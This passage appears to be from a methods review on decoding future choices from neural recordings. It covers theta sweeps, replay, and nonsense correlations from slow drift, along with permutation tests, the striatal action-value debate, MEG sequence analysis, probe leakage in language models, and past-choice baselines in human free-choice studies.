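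A small sample of cells can produce similar jumps because, as with replay, a couple of spikes from one cell can dominate the decoding. A cell with a field in the left arm could send the decoded position there almost by itself, and a cell with a field in the right arm could move it there a moment later. Requiring several cells to fire in order guards against this, but in Chadwick and colleagues' simulations, the decoded distances ahead and behind changed with the minimum number of cells required.

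A time bin as long as a theta cycle averages the positions behind, at and ahead of the rat, and can hide a sweep completely. Bins of 20 milliseconds can follow the sweep, but they contain so few spikes that single cells have more influence on the decoded position.

### Sweeps and replay as predictors of the turn

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Tang, Shin and Jadhav, 2021) compared several kinds of sequence in the same animals. Nine rats learned a W-shaped maze in one day. From the centre well, a rat had to run along the stem and enter the side arm it had not just visited. By the last session, the rats chose correctly on 81% of these runs. The researchers recorded an average of 44 place cells in CA1 and 30 cells in the prefrontal cortex, which rats also need for this task.

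With 120-millisecond bins, activity in both CA1 and prefrontal cortex predicted the coming turn while the rat was still on the stem. To study theta sequences, Tang and colleagues used 20-millisecond bins to decode theta cycles with at least five active cells, and kept those that passed a test against 1,000 shifts of the place bins. Before the junction, CA1 sequences represented both arms about equally and did not predict the turn, while prefrontal sequences favoured the chosen arm and predicted the turn above chance. After the junction, sequences in both regions mostly followed the path the rat had taken.

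Tang and colleagues interpret the even split in CA1 as deliberation between alternatives. A decoder that could not distinguish the two paths on the shared stem would also produce an even split. They answer that CA1 activity in the longer bins distinguished left from right better than prefrontal activity did. This makes a general failure of the decoder less likely, although the decoder has far fewer spikes to use in a 20-millisecond bin.

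Tang and colleagues also ran a control modelled on Foster and Wilson's, giving each spike a phase drawn at random from those at which its cell had fired at that position. Real sequences scored higher than the control sequences in both regions, and the team concluded that phase precession could not fully explain the real ones. They do not cite Chadwick and colleagues, and their description (choose a phase, then shift the spike's time to match) does not make clear whether they avoided the conversion error. The result adds little evidence for coordination until someone repeats the test with the corrected method.

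Errors were more informative than correct runs, in which the next arm is always the opposite of the last one and a memory of the last arm therefore predicts the turn perfectly. On an error, the rat re-enters the arm it has just left, so the same memory would predict the wrong turn. Prefrontal theta sequences related to the rat's actual choice in much the same way on both kinds of trial, which would not happen if they were a simple trace of the previous arm.

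Replay before the run, while the rat waited at the centre well, did distinguish correct trials from errors. Tang and colleagues measured how closely joint activity in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex during this replay matched each of the two possible paths, and a classifier given these measurements identified correct and incorrect trials better than chance. They suggest that replay sets the destination and that activity during the run maintains it.

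This comparison does not show that replay predicts the turn better than theta does. The replay classifier's inputs were the match to the path the rat later took and the match to the other path, but an observer would not know which path the rat would take while it was still at the centre well. The two classifiers also predicted different things, left or right for theta and correct or incorrect for replay. The replay events only had to beat a shuffle of their time bins, which is a lenient test on its own.

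The length of a sweep is even harder to interpret. Sequences reached farther ahead when rats ran towards a choice than when they returned. This might suggest planning, but place fields also had longer leading tails on outbound runs, so cells ahead of the rat began to fire sooner. *Neuronal sequences during theta rely on behavior-dependent spatial maps* (Parra-Barrero, Diba and Cheng, 2021) likewise traces sweeps to maps shaped by the animal's habits. Look-ahead distance depends on how fast the animal typically runs at a place rather than on its current speed, as Parra-Barrero and Cheng (2023) also discuss. A long sweep before a junction may therefore reflect an established running habit, so studies should match places for typical speed before treating it as deliberation.

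### Disrupting theta during learning

Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, manipulated the timing directly by using light to activate neurons in the medial septum, which helps to pace theta. They did this whenever a rat was running and theta was in its rising phase, when positions ahead of the animal usually appear. The light reached the intended neurons in six rats. Four others, in which the virus or the optic fibre had missed its target, served as controls, and periods without stimulation were a second comparison within each animal.

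The stimulation weakened theta and disrupted theta sequences but preserved the cells' place fields. It did not change running speed or the rate, length or content of replay at rest. Rats that received it on about two thirds of trials were much worse at learning the part of an alternation task that depends on remembering the previous arm, but they learned the simpler runs normally. An earlier experiment by other researchers had disrupted both theta sequences and later replay, so it could not show which mattered.

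Joshi and colleagues' result makes it harder to dismiss the fine timing of spikes as a useless by-product. It does not establish that rats use the decoded future, because the stimulation altered the whole rhythm, including the parts of each cycle that represent the present and the past. eLife's editors called the study important but rated its evidence incomplete, mainly because the analyses were limited and some protocols were not fully described. The experiment also does not settle the argument over coordination, because independent cells that share a theta rhythm would also lose their common order if the rhythm broke down.

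## Slow drift and autocorrelation

In the T-maze case, a decoder predicted the rat's turn on 70% of 200 trials, and it did worse on all 1,000 shuffles of the turn labels. That comparison assumes the trials are independent. If the rat's habits and the neurons' firing rates both drift over the session, shuffling removes the drift from the labels, so the decoder easily does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

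### Why unrelated signals correlate

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with its own earlier values. Slowly changing signals are highly autocorrelated, and two of them can appear strongly related even when they are unrelated. Harris recounts in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* that the statistician Udny Yule named this a "nonsense correlation" in 1926, using the example of mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

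Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, deliberately produced a modern example of spurious correlation by comparing the firing rates of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin during the same minutes. At the 0.05 level, 70.5% of the neurons correlated with the price. When Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, which have no autocorrelation, the share fell to 4.9%. After a strict correction for the number of neurons tested, 34.7% still correlated with Bitcoin, so multiple comparisons do not fully explain the result. Filtering the slow trends out of the price removed many of the correlations, but filtering out the faster fluctuations removed none.

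Real recordings drift for many reasons, such as changes in the animal's behaviour during a session and movement of the brain relative to the electrodes. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a neuron that the electrode picks up for the first 100 trials and then loses. If the reward or stimulus happened to favour the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to encode "left".

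Harris defines a real correlation over imagined repeats of the experiment. Let x be the whole history of neural activity in a session and y the whole history of behaviour. The two are uncorrelated if P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) over these repeats, however autocorrelated x and y each are. Showing a real relationship therefore requires showing that it would hold in repeat after repeat with the same decoder weights. A good prediction within one session does not show this, because the session is in one sense a single sample.

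### How many independent trials remain

For drift of a simple kind, one can calculate how much evidence the trials contain. Let a and b be the lag-one autocorrelations of the two signals, meaning the correlation of each signal with its own value one trial earlier. The effective number of independent trials is approximately

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With independent trials, the correlation between two unrelated signals varies around zero with a variance of about 1/n. When both signals are autocorrelated, neighbouring trials repeat part of the same evidence. The overlap is ab for trials one apart, (ab)² for trials two apart, and so on. Together, these overlaps multiply the variance by 1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + …) = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab), which is equivalent to dividing n by that factor. If either a or b is zero, the variance is not inflated, which is why Meijer's random numbers caused no problem.

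Suppose the rat in the T-maze repeats its previous turn on 95% of trials. The turns then have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the decoder's output is equally persistent, ab is 0.81 and

n_eff = 200 × 0.19/1.81 ≈ 21

The accuracy that an unrelated decoder exceeds only 5% of the time is 56% with 200 independent trials and about 68% with 21. An accuracy of 70% is still significant at the 5% level, but its p-value rises from below 0.001 to about 0.03. Even 0.03 is too low, because the formula applies to two fixed signals, whereas training can draw on any of 40 neurons and gives more weight to those whose drift happens to match the turns.

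The formula also requires both signals to be stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same throughout the session. Each signal must keep returning to the same average, and its correlation with its past values must decay at a steady rate. A neuron whose signal disappears halfway through the session meets neither condition. A random walk, in which each trial adds a random step to the previous value, never settles around an average, and its lag-one autocorrelation is effectively 1. If both signals are random walks, the formula gives zero independent trials however long the session lasts.

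Close to that limit, small errors in a and b matter. With 200 trials, about 10 independent trials remain if both are 0.95, and only two if both are 0.99. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, warn that a few hundred trials give badly biased estimates of autocorrelation over the tens of trials that matter for learning. A longer session may not help either. When they doubled the number of blocks in a simulated experiment, the share of random-walk neurons that passed the test did not fall. That share should grow with more trials, because the effect needed to pass the ordinary test shrinks while the neurons' activity keeps drifting.

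### Common remedies that fail

Harris compared ways of dealing with the problem on simulated data. Each session had 10 cells and 200 trials. Each cell's firing rate contained an average of two gradual steps up or down at random times, plus slowly varying noise. The behaviour was either a block variable that switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials, or a continuous variable that drifted in the same way as the firing rates. Neither variable had any connection to the cells, but ordinary linear regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations of each kind.

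| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, runs of consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting, training only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift, conservative version | 2.7% | 2.9% |

(For cross-validation and forecasting, a false positive means that predictions from the cells beat predictions made without them.)

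Cross-validation, the standard protection against overfitting, does not adequately control for slow drift. When the held-out trials are scattered through the session, each one has close neighbours in the training data, and the decoder can simply interpolate between them. Holding out runs of consecutive trials reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a slow trend can extend from the training trials into the held-out ones.

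Some alternatives keep more of the drift than an ordinary shuffle does, but still alter it. A circular shift slides the neural recording along in time and moves the part that falls off one end to the other. Unless the recording ends at the level where it began, this creates a sudden jump in the middle. The jump makes behaviour harder to predict from the shifted data, which gives the real data an unfair advantage. Phase randomisation splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each by a random amount and adds them up again. The new signal must end close to where it started and has more fast fluctuations than the original, which also favours the real data.

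Detrending is an attempt to remove the drift before the test. A researcher may subtract a straight line, or predict each value from the one before and keep only the remainder. This works if the drift closely follows the assumed model. The drift in Harris's simulated cells did not, and slow trends were still visible after detrending. The false-positive rates of cross-validation, circular shifts, phase randomisation and detrending ranged up to 100%.

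### Tests that respect the drift

The pseudosession test applies when the experimenter generates the behavioural variable at random. In the T-maze, a computer might decide which arm to reward on each trial, following a rule that includes long blocks. The test has four steps:

1. Train a decoder to predict the real sequence from the neural activity, and record its score.
2. Use the same rule to generate a new sequence that the rat never experienced.
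3. Retrain the decoder on the new sequence with the neural activity unchanged, and record that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of scores at least as good as the real one.

Drift helps the decoder as much with the invented sequences as with the real one. The test needs no assumption about how neurons behave, and any measure of decoding success is valid, although a poor one will miss real effects. Because the experimenter set the sequence at random, a significant result also shows that the sequence influenced the neurons. However, the test is severely limited for research on planning, because if the rat chooses its own turns, nobody knows the rule that generates them.

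Session permutation handles free choices but needs several sessions recorded under the same conditions. The researcher first adds up how well each session's neural activity predicts the behaviour of that session:

V = Σ V(xₛ, yₛ)

Here xₛ and yₛ are the activity and behaviour in session s. The researcher then pairs each session's activity with the behaviour from another session, retrains the decoder, and repeats this for different pairings. This swaps whole sessions, so it preserves the drift within each one. Five sessions allow 120 pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. The electrodes need not record the same neurons in every session, but if they don't, the result applies to the population and not to particular cells.

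A third factor can still produce a relationship across sessions. Harris gives the example of an animal whose behaviour and recording quality both deteriorate over successive days. If the sessions come from different animals, differences in strategy may correlate with differences in the number of neurons recorded.

With three sessions there are only six pairings, so p cannot fall below 1/6. Permute-match tests, introduced in 2025, avoid this limit by checking for a perfect match, in which each session's activity predicts that session's behaviour better than any other session's. Suppose activity and behaviour are unrelated, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃, which add up to 1, be the chances that a session's activity best matches the first, second or third behavioural record. The chance that all three sessions' activity best matches their own records is p₁p₂p₃, which is at most (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 0.037.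 For n sessions the upper bound is 1/nⁿ.

The researcher can also check for a match in the other direction, from behaviour to activity. In the sequential version, a perfect match in the direction chosen first gives p = 1/nⁿ, and a perfect match only in the other direction gives p = 2/nⁿ. If neither direction matches perfectly, the researcher uses the p-value from the ordinary permutation test. The sessions must be independent repeats drawn from the same distribution, so three days of one rat learning a maze would not qualify.

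If there is only one session, the linear shift test may work. It compares a central stretch of behaviour with the neural activity from the same trials, then with activity from slightly earlier or later trials. Unlike a circular shift, it discards the ends of the recording and never joins them up. For 200 trials and shifts of up to N = 19 trials, the central stretch has 162 trials and there are 39 possible alignments. Let m be the number of alignments, including the real one, that give at least as strong a relationship as the real one. The conservative test rejects the null hypothesis if

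m ≤ α(N + 1)

At α = 0.05 the right-hand side is 1, so the real alignment must score higher than all 38 others. This guarantees a false-positive rate of no more than 5% if the two signals are independent and at least one is stationary. In Harris's simulations, the test detected every real relationship with the block variable and 89% of those with the continuous variable.

Stationarity is hard to check because it is a property of all the sessions that could have occurred. If rats reliably slow down towards the end of a session, running speed is not stationary, however smooth it looks in one recording. Harris also shifted the block variable, which was not stationary because every session began with the same block. Only 1.9% of simulations gave false positives, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that the test is valid for other nonstationary variables.

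In Meijer's data from real neurons, 41.5% of neurons correlated significantly with the Bitcoin price when tested against ordinary shuffles of the price. That fell to 5.6% when the test used prices from other dates, a form of session permutation, and to 4.2% when it used a linear shift.

Neither test can detect a real signal of the coming turn if a rat in a maze alternates perfectly between left and right. Shifting the activity by two trials leaves the pattern of turns unchanged. Shifting it by one swaps the left and right labels, which a retrained decoder learns just as easily. Swapping one perfectly alternating session for another has the same effect. The tests can provide evidence only when the rat makes errors or otherwise departs from the pattern.

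Harris also describes a test for whether neural activity relates to one variable beyond its relation to another, such as to the coming turn beyond running speed. Let Xᵢ be the turns in session i, Yᵢ the activity and Zᵢ the running speed. For each pair of sessions, the researcher removes from Yᵢ everything that a linear combination of Zᵢ and Zⱼ can account for, and compares the remainder with the turns of both sessions:

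Gᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ρ(Xᵢ; PᵢⱼYᵢ) − ρ(Xⱼ; PᵢⱼYᵢ)]

Pᵢⱼ performs the removal, ρ measures the strength of a relationship, and N is now the number of sessions. If the activity has no further relation to the turns, G averages zero. A t-test can test whether the average differs from zero when the values of G are roughly symmetrical. The test is approximate and assumes that running speed affects the neurons linearly.

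### The dispute over striatal action values

The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Many researchers believe that neurons there represent action values, which are estimates of the reward that each available action will bring. In the usual model, an animal updates the value Q of the action it has just taken by

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R(t) − Q(t))

where R is the reward received and α the learning rate. The higher an action's value, the more likely the animal is to choose it next. A neuron that represents this value would therefore contain information about the coming choice. Studies had classed between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons as action-value neurons because their firing correlated with the estimated value of exactly one action.

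Values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates drift, so the two can produce nonsense correlations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk. It classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, when slightly less than 10% were expected by chance. They then paired real recordings with values from unrelated simulated experiments. The analysis classed 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons. In recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the figure was 43%.

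When applied to the basal ganglia neurons and the values from the rats' own sessions, the standard analysis classed 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons at the 0.01 level. The share fell to 3.6% under session permutation, which required a neuron to correlate more strongly with the values from its own session than with those from nearly all other sessions. Chance alone would produce about 2%, because each neuron was tested at the 0.01 level for each of two actions.

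Session permutation also misses real effects. Among simulated neurons that represented action values, it identified 29%, compared with 42% for the standard analysis. It therefore found about a third fewer true cases than the standard analysis in the simulation, but removed almost nine tenths of the apparent cases in the recordings, so lower power is unlikely to explain the whole drop in the recordings.

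Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose an experiment that avoids the problem. Each combination of reward probabilities has its own colour, and the colours appear in random order across trials. Once the animal has learned the colours, the researcher compares firing with the reward probabilities, which have no autocorrelation. Values estimated from the animal's choices would still drift. In simulations of this design, 59% of real action-value neurons were correctly identified, and 8.5% of random-walk neurons were misclassified as action-value neurons, a rate no higher than chance.

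Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats over 383 sessions. The rats chose between the two arms of a modified T-maze, and the researchers analysed neural activity from the two seconds before the rats could run. Reward probabilities stayed fixed for blocks of about 40 trials, and the other arm always became the better one in the next block.

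Shin and colleagues object that session permutation is too strict for this design. Sequences of values are similar in sessions that begin with the same better arm, and roughly mirror images in sessions that begin with opposite ones. A neuron that represents the values in its own session will therefore also correlate with the values in many other sessions. Their version of the pseudosession test had a similar drawback because it kept each session's block structure. It also depended on how accurately a learning model simulated the rats' choices.

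They prefer phase randomisation, which they found kept false positives at about 5% in simulated neurons. But these neurons followed

x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + ε

where ε is random noise. Such a neuron retains only about a tenth of a disturbance after 10 trials, and its drift is stationary. Harris found phase randomisation unsafe for neurons with steps in their firing that could last for the rest of the session. Shin and colleagues matched their neurons to the average trial-to-trial autocorrelation in the recordings, but matching that number does not reproduce a neuron that fades away or disappears.

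Their strongest evidence comes from session permutation, the test they consider too strict, because excessive strictness cannot explain a positive result. With this test, the share of action-value neurons was still significantly above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. One weakness is the final step, a binomial test comparing this share with chance. It treats neurons as independent, although those recorded together can share the same drift. A test that counted sessions or animals instead would be more convincing.

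The two papers analysed different recordings, so both results can be right. Some value-related signal probably exists in Shin and colleagues' data, but the high percentages from the standard analysis do not reliably show how common it is.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also raised a second criticism, unrelated to drift. The standard analysis can mistake neurons that represent the probability of choosing an action for action-value neurons, because that probability correlates with the values of both actions. When they simulated such neurons in a model that learned without calculating any values, the analysis classed 38% of them as action-value neurons. Shin and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing neurons' responses to the sum of the two values with their responses to the difference, using the difference as a stand-in for choice probability. They found neurons with many mixtures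 of these signals, and few that responded to a single action value alone.

### A different null for each variable

A large experiment usually has some variables that the experimenter controls and others that the animal controls, so one test cannot cover them all. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that includes Harris, faced this problem with recordings from 139 mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the solution. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. After the first 90 trials, the pattern was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely side switched.

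For the side of the stimulus, they generated 200 pseudosessions with the program's own rules. For the mouse's choice and its reward, they first fitted a model to each session's behaviour. In the model, the mouse's expectation π that the stimulus will appear on the right depends on a running average of its choices:

πₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)πₜ + α·I(aₜ > 0)

The last term is α if the mouse chose right on trial t and zero if it chose left. They combined this expectation with invented stimuli to produce synthetic sessions of choices and rewards. No such model exists for wheel speed, so they made "imposter sessions" by joining the trials of all other sessions and cutting out random stretches as long as the session under test.

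The decoder went through the same cross-validation with each set of invented or borrowed labels. The held-out trials were scattered among the training trials, an arrangement that gave 100% false positives in Harris's simulations. It does little harm here because it raises the null scores too.

Synthetic and imposter sessions give weaker protection than true pseudosessions. The mice performed worse and reacted more slowly towards the end of a session. If neural activity also changes late in the session for an unrelated reason, a synthetic session will lack the matching change in behaviour unless the model that generates it includes that change. An imposter session can begin in the middle of one mouse's session and end in the next, so a trend that all sessions share will appear at the wrong time. In both cases, a decoder could predict the real labels better than the control labels only because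 of these slow trends.

For single neurons, Meshulam and colleagues shuffled the labels within each block while holding the other task variables fixed. This controls for drift between blocks but not within them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found that tests using within-block permutation still misclassified unrelated neurons as action-value neurons. Shin and colleagues found that this kind of permutation brought the false positive rate closer to 5% but left it significantly too high.

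### Sequences in human recordings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Researchers use it to look for replay in people, but it cannot pick out individual place cells. They show a volunteer several pictures and train a decoder to recognise the brain's response to each one. They then apply the decoders to a period of rest, which gives one time series per picture, and check whether the decoded response to picture A tends to precede the response to picture B.

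In *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021) explain how autocorrelation can make decoded states appear to follow an order when they don't. The decoded signals for states A and B may tend to rise together, perhaps because the two decoders rely on some of the same sensors. If B's signal also persists, A's signal now will correlate with B's signal 40 milliseconds later. The data will then seem to contain a sequence from A to B, even though the two signals rose at the same time.

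The remedy is to predict B's later value from A while also taking account of B's present value. Since the decoders measure B imperfectly, Liu and colleagues include the signals for all the pictures at once:

X(t + Δt) = X(t)β

Each entry of the matrix β is the influence of one picture's signal on another's after a delay of Δt, with the other signals held constant. A second regression compares β with the order that the volunteer learned. It has separate terms for the forward order, the reverse order, the average of all transitions, and the tendency of each signal to predict itself. The weight on the forward or reverse order is the "sequenceness" at that delay.

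Brain rhythms need an extra correction. At rest, MEG recordings contain a strong alpha rhythm of about 10 cycles per second. If this rhythm reaches some sensors slightly before others, the signal for A may repeatedly peak a quarter of a cycle before the signal for B. Controlling for B's present value does not remove this pattern, because B is at zero when A peaks. Liu and colleagues therefore also control for the signals one full cycle, or 100 milliseconds, away.

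The significance test shuffles the names of the pictures rather than the time points. Shuffling time points destroys the smoothness of the signals and produces many false positives. Circular shifts also fail, because replay and other activity come in bursts. Shuffling names leaves every signal intact and changes only which transitions count as the learned order. If the delay is unknown in advance, the null distribution uses each shuffle's highest score across all delays, because the real data's score is also the highest across those delays.

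The researchers checked the method on the resting activity of 22 people who had not yet seen the pictures and so could not replay them. The measured false-positive rates closely matched the expected ones. However, training could make the responses to A and B more alike than the responses to other pairs. The names would then no longer be interchangeable, and the test might report a sequence that isn't there. Giving each volunteer a different order guards against similarities in the pictures themselves, but not against those that learning creates.

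A method that is protected against false positives can still miss real replay. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* reports an MEG study that found no replay while volunteers rested after learning. To find out why, the researchers inserted artificial replay into real resting activity recorded before the experiment. Their analysis reached significance only when the inserted replay occurred more than once per second. Simulations built entirely from artificial data had made the method look more sensitive. A negative result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that replay did not occur.

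### Related samples in network data

Samples from a trained language model can be related to one another, even though the weights do not drift during data collection and prompt order makes no difference if each run starts afresh. Suppose the 200 couplets in the earlier example came from 40 first lines, each in five slightly different wordings. With an ordinary tenfold split, almost every test line would have a close copy in the training data. The probe could match the test line to that copy and output the copy's ending, and the effective sample size would be closer to 40 than 200.

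Machine-learning researchers call this leakage between training and test data. Hidden states at neighbouring tokens can cause it, because they come from nearly the same text and may share a label, such as the word that will end the line. Successive positions in a board game can too, because they share most of their pieces and many of the same future moves. The remedy is to put each whole couplet, game or family of prompts in either the training data or the test data. Any shuffle used to test significance should use the same groups.

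Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on 852 activations from a language model to detect whether a passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Each example had two versions, one with a conflict and one without. With a random split, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. The random split had often put one version in the training set and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test set, so matching a test example to its near-copy gave the wrong answer. Near-copies that share a label, like the reworded couplets, should raise the score instead.

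*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) measured this kind of leakage in five models. It trained one version of each model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then used probes to tell the two versions apart. It scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Keeping all activations from the same question on the same side of the train-test split lowered the AUC by less than 0.007 in most models, and by 0.0192 at most. Leakage was therefore minor here, although most of the probes had nearly perfect scores, so leakage could not have raised them much.

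Grouping by question also failed to reveal a larger weakness, which was that the probes depended on how the questions were phrased. They worked on new questions, but when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell almost to chance. A probe for planned rhymes could have the same weakness if all its couplets came from one template. Splitting the couplets by first line would not reveal this, so the researcher would also have to test the probe on couplets written in a different way.

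## Information about the future that the present and past already hold

Suppose the T-maze decoder has passed every test for slow drift, so its 70% accuracy reflects a real relation between activity on the stem and the coming turn. That relation may still arise because both depend on the previous turn. If the rat tends to repeat its last turn, any neuron that stores the last turn will help to predict the next one. Session permutation would not expose this, because such neurons match the turns of their own session better than those of other sessions. This is a concern for splitter cells, some of which may reflect only where the rat has been.

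### Gain over a baseline

The researcher needs to know whether the activity Z predicts the future F better than the present and past X do alone. Conditional mutual information measures the difference:

I(F; Z | X) = H(F | X) − H(F | X, Z)

This is the uncertainty about the next turn that the activity removes for someone who already knows the present and past. To estimate it, the researcher trains two decoders. One is the present-and-past baseline, which might receive the last few turns, the rat's speed and the direction of its head. The other receives the same variables plus the spikes. Over n held-out trials, the gain is

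gain = (1/n) Σₜ log₂ [ q(fₜ | xₜ, zₜ) / q(fₜ | xₜ) ]

where q is the probability that each decoder gave to the turn the rat went on to make. If both sets of probabilities are correct, the expected gain equals the conditional mutual information in bits.

Now suppose the rat repeats its last turn on 75% of trials, and the neurons carry only that last turn, which a decoder reads with 90% accuracy. The decoder predicts the next turn correctly if it reads the last turn correctly and the rat repeats it, or if it misreads the last turn and the rat switches:

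0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

That is the original 70%, with no plan anywhere. Someone who simply wrote down the last turn would score 75%.

Neurons that carried only the next turn, and carried it imperfectly, could also give 70%. The two cases differ on other tests:

| Test | Neurons carry only the last turn | Neurons carry only the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn, all 200 trials | 70% | 70% |
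| Next turn, 150 trials on which the rat repeats | 90% | 70% |
| Next turn, 50 trials on which it switches | 10% | 70% |
| Next turn, 100 balanced trials | 50% | 70% |
| Last turn, all 200 trials | 90% | 60% |
| Gain over knowing the last turn | 0 bits | 0.09 bits |

(The balanced set has 25 trials of each pair: left then left, left then right, right then left, right then right.)

Accuracy can hide a real gain in information. In the right-hand column, a decoder that combines the activity with the last turn scores 75%, the same as the last turn alone. The last turn favours a repeat by 3 to 1, and the activity can favour a switch by at most 7 to 3, so the best guess is always a repeat. The activity only shows when to be less confident in that guess, which adds 0.09 bits of information.

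Activity that predicts the future better than the baseline does must add information that the baseline lacks, because I(F; Z | X) is at least I(F; Z) − I(F; X). Activity that predicts worse than the baseline may or may not add information, as both columns of the table show.

All of this depends on a good baseline. If the camera records only the rat's position, neurons that track its posture may seem to encode the upcoming turn. The same error can occur if the baseline includes posture but can't fit its relation to the turn.

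The habit of repeating was much stronger in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023). Mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose between food and water hundreds of times, and when the two needs were roughly balanced they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The researchers recorded many hundreds of neurons across the brain and decoded the coming choice from activity in the second before an odour signalled that the rewards were available. The decoder still predicted the choice with high accuracy on held-out trials around switches between food and water, where a memory of the last choice helps less.

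A memory of the last choice helps less the closer the trials are to the switch, but with five trials from each side, it would still predict nine of the ten choices correctly. Richman and colleagues also found that small body movements predicted the choice, but neural activity predicted it better, so the activity must have held information about the choice that the measured movements did not.

### Predicting people's choices from brain scans

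The best-known human case is *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Volunteers lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks neural activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. They watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the button with about 60% accuracy 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated that the predictive information was present up to 10 seconds before the decision. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) reported accuracy of up to 57% on the same task.

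People are bad at producing random sequences, so their earlier presses might predict the next one just as well. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, checked this by giving the task to 20 students without a scanner. Each student pressed a button 32 times, and a linear classifier had to predict each press from the one before it. Soon and colleagues had excluded 24 of their 36 candidates for favouring one button. The same rule left 12 of the students, and the classifier predicted their presses with 61.6% accuracy. For 19 of the 20 students it scored 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. (The remaining student had pressed left 31 times.)

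A second experiment copied a study in which people privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. In the original study, researchers decoded the choice from one brain region with 71% accuracy and from another with 61%. Predicting the choice from the previous choice alone was 64.1% accurate.

These figures are rough, since the scores of the 12 selected students ranged from 27% to 82%. Similar percentages in different people also can't show that the brain decoder used the same information as the classifier. Lages and Jaworska accept that their results are not enough to dismiss the original findings.

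Lages and Jaworska do identify a gap in the original precautions. Soon and colleagues had trained their decoder on equal numbers of left and right presses, but this does not balance the presses that came before. If successive presses are not independent, the previous press holds information about the next, which the decoder can exploit. Otherwise, the imbalance does little harm. Lages and Jaworska therefore recommend equal numbers of all four pairs of successive presses, as in the balanced row of the table.

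In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), Soon, Allefeld and colleagues replied by reanalysing their own data. Their participants' previous choice did predict the next one with 62% to 64% accuracy, or about 0.05 bits per choice, while a decoder with 60% accuracy provides only 0.03. The brain signal did not predict the next choice better than the previous choice did, so comparing their accuracy can't show whether the signal added any information.

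Their better argument is about how precise a leftover memory would have to be. If the last press predicts the next with 63% accuracy, and the brain signal carries only the last press with accuracy q, then a 60% score requires

0.63q + 0.37(1 − q) = 0.60

which gives q ≈ 0.88. The decoder would have to identify a press made many seconds ago with 88% accuracy, when even the motor cortex gave only about 75% a few seconds after a press. Soon and colleagues then relabelled every trial with the previous choice and ran the decoder again. They found no decodable information about that choice in the predictive regions, and the scores were significantly lower than for the coming choice.

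I find this convincing against a simple leftover trace.

Other influences of the past are harder to rule out. A person might follow a rule that spans several presses, or activity might signal "switch" or "repeat" without identifying the previous press, as Lages and Jaworska suggest. A switch-or-repeat signal would concern the coming choice, so one could fairly call it preparation. Running the decoder separately on presses that follow a left and presses that follow a right would test directly whether it predicts better than the last press alone, although each scanning run contained only about 10 choices.

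In a later study, *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* (Koenig-Robert and Pearson, 2019), people chose which of two striped patterns to imagine, and the researchers decoded the choice even further ahead, up to 11 seconds before it. Participants took only 5.5 seconds on average to choose, so the earliest signals would typically fall in the blank interval after the previous trial. They also switched patterns on 58.6% of trials, so always guessing "switch" would beat chance. The researchers trained classifiers on one trial, tested them on the next and found nothing above chance. This again counts against a leftover trace of the previous trial, but it does not measure how much better the decoder predicts than the last choice alone.

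### A ramp made by averaging

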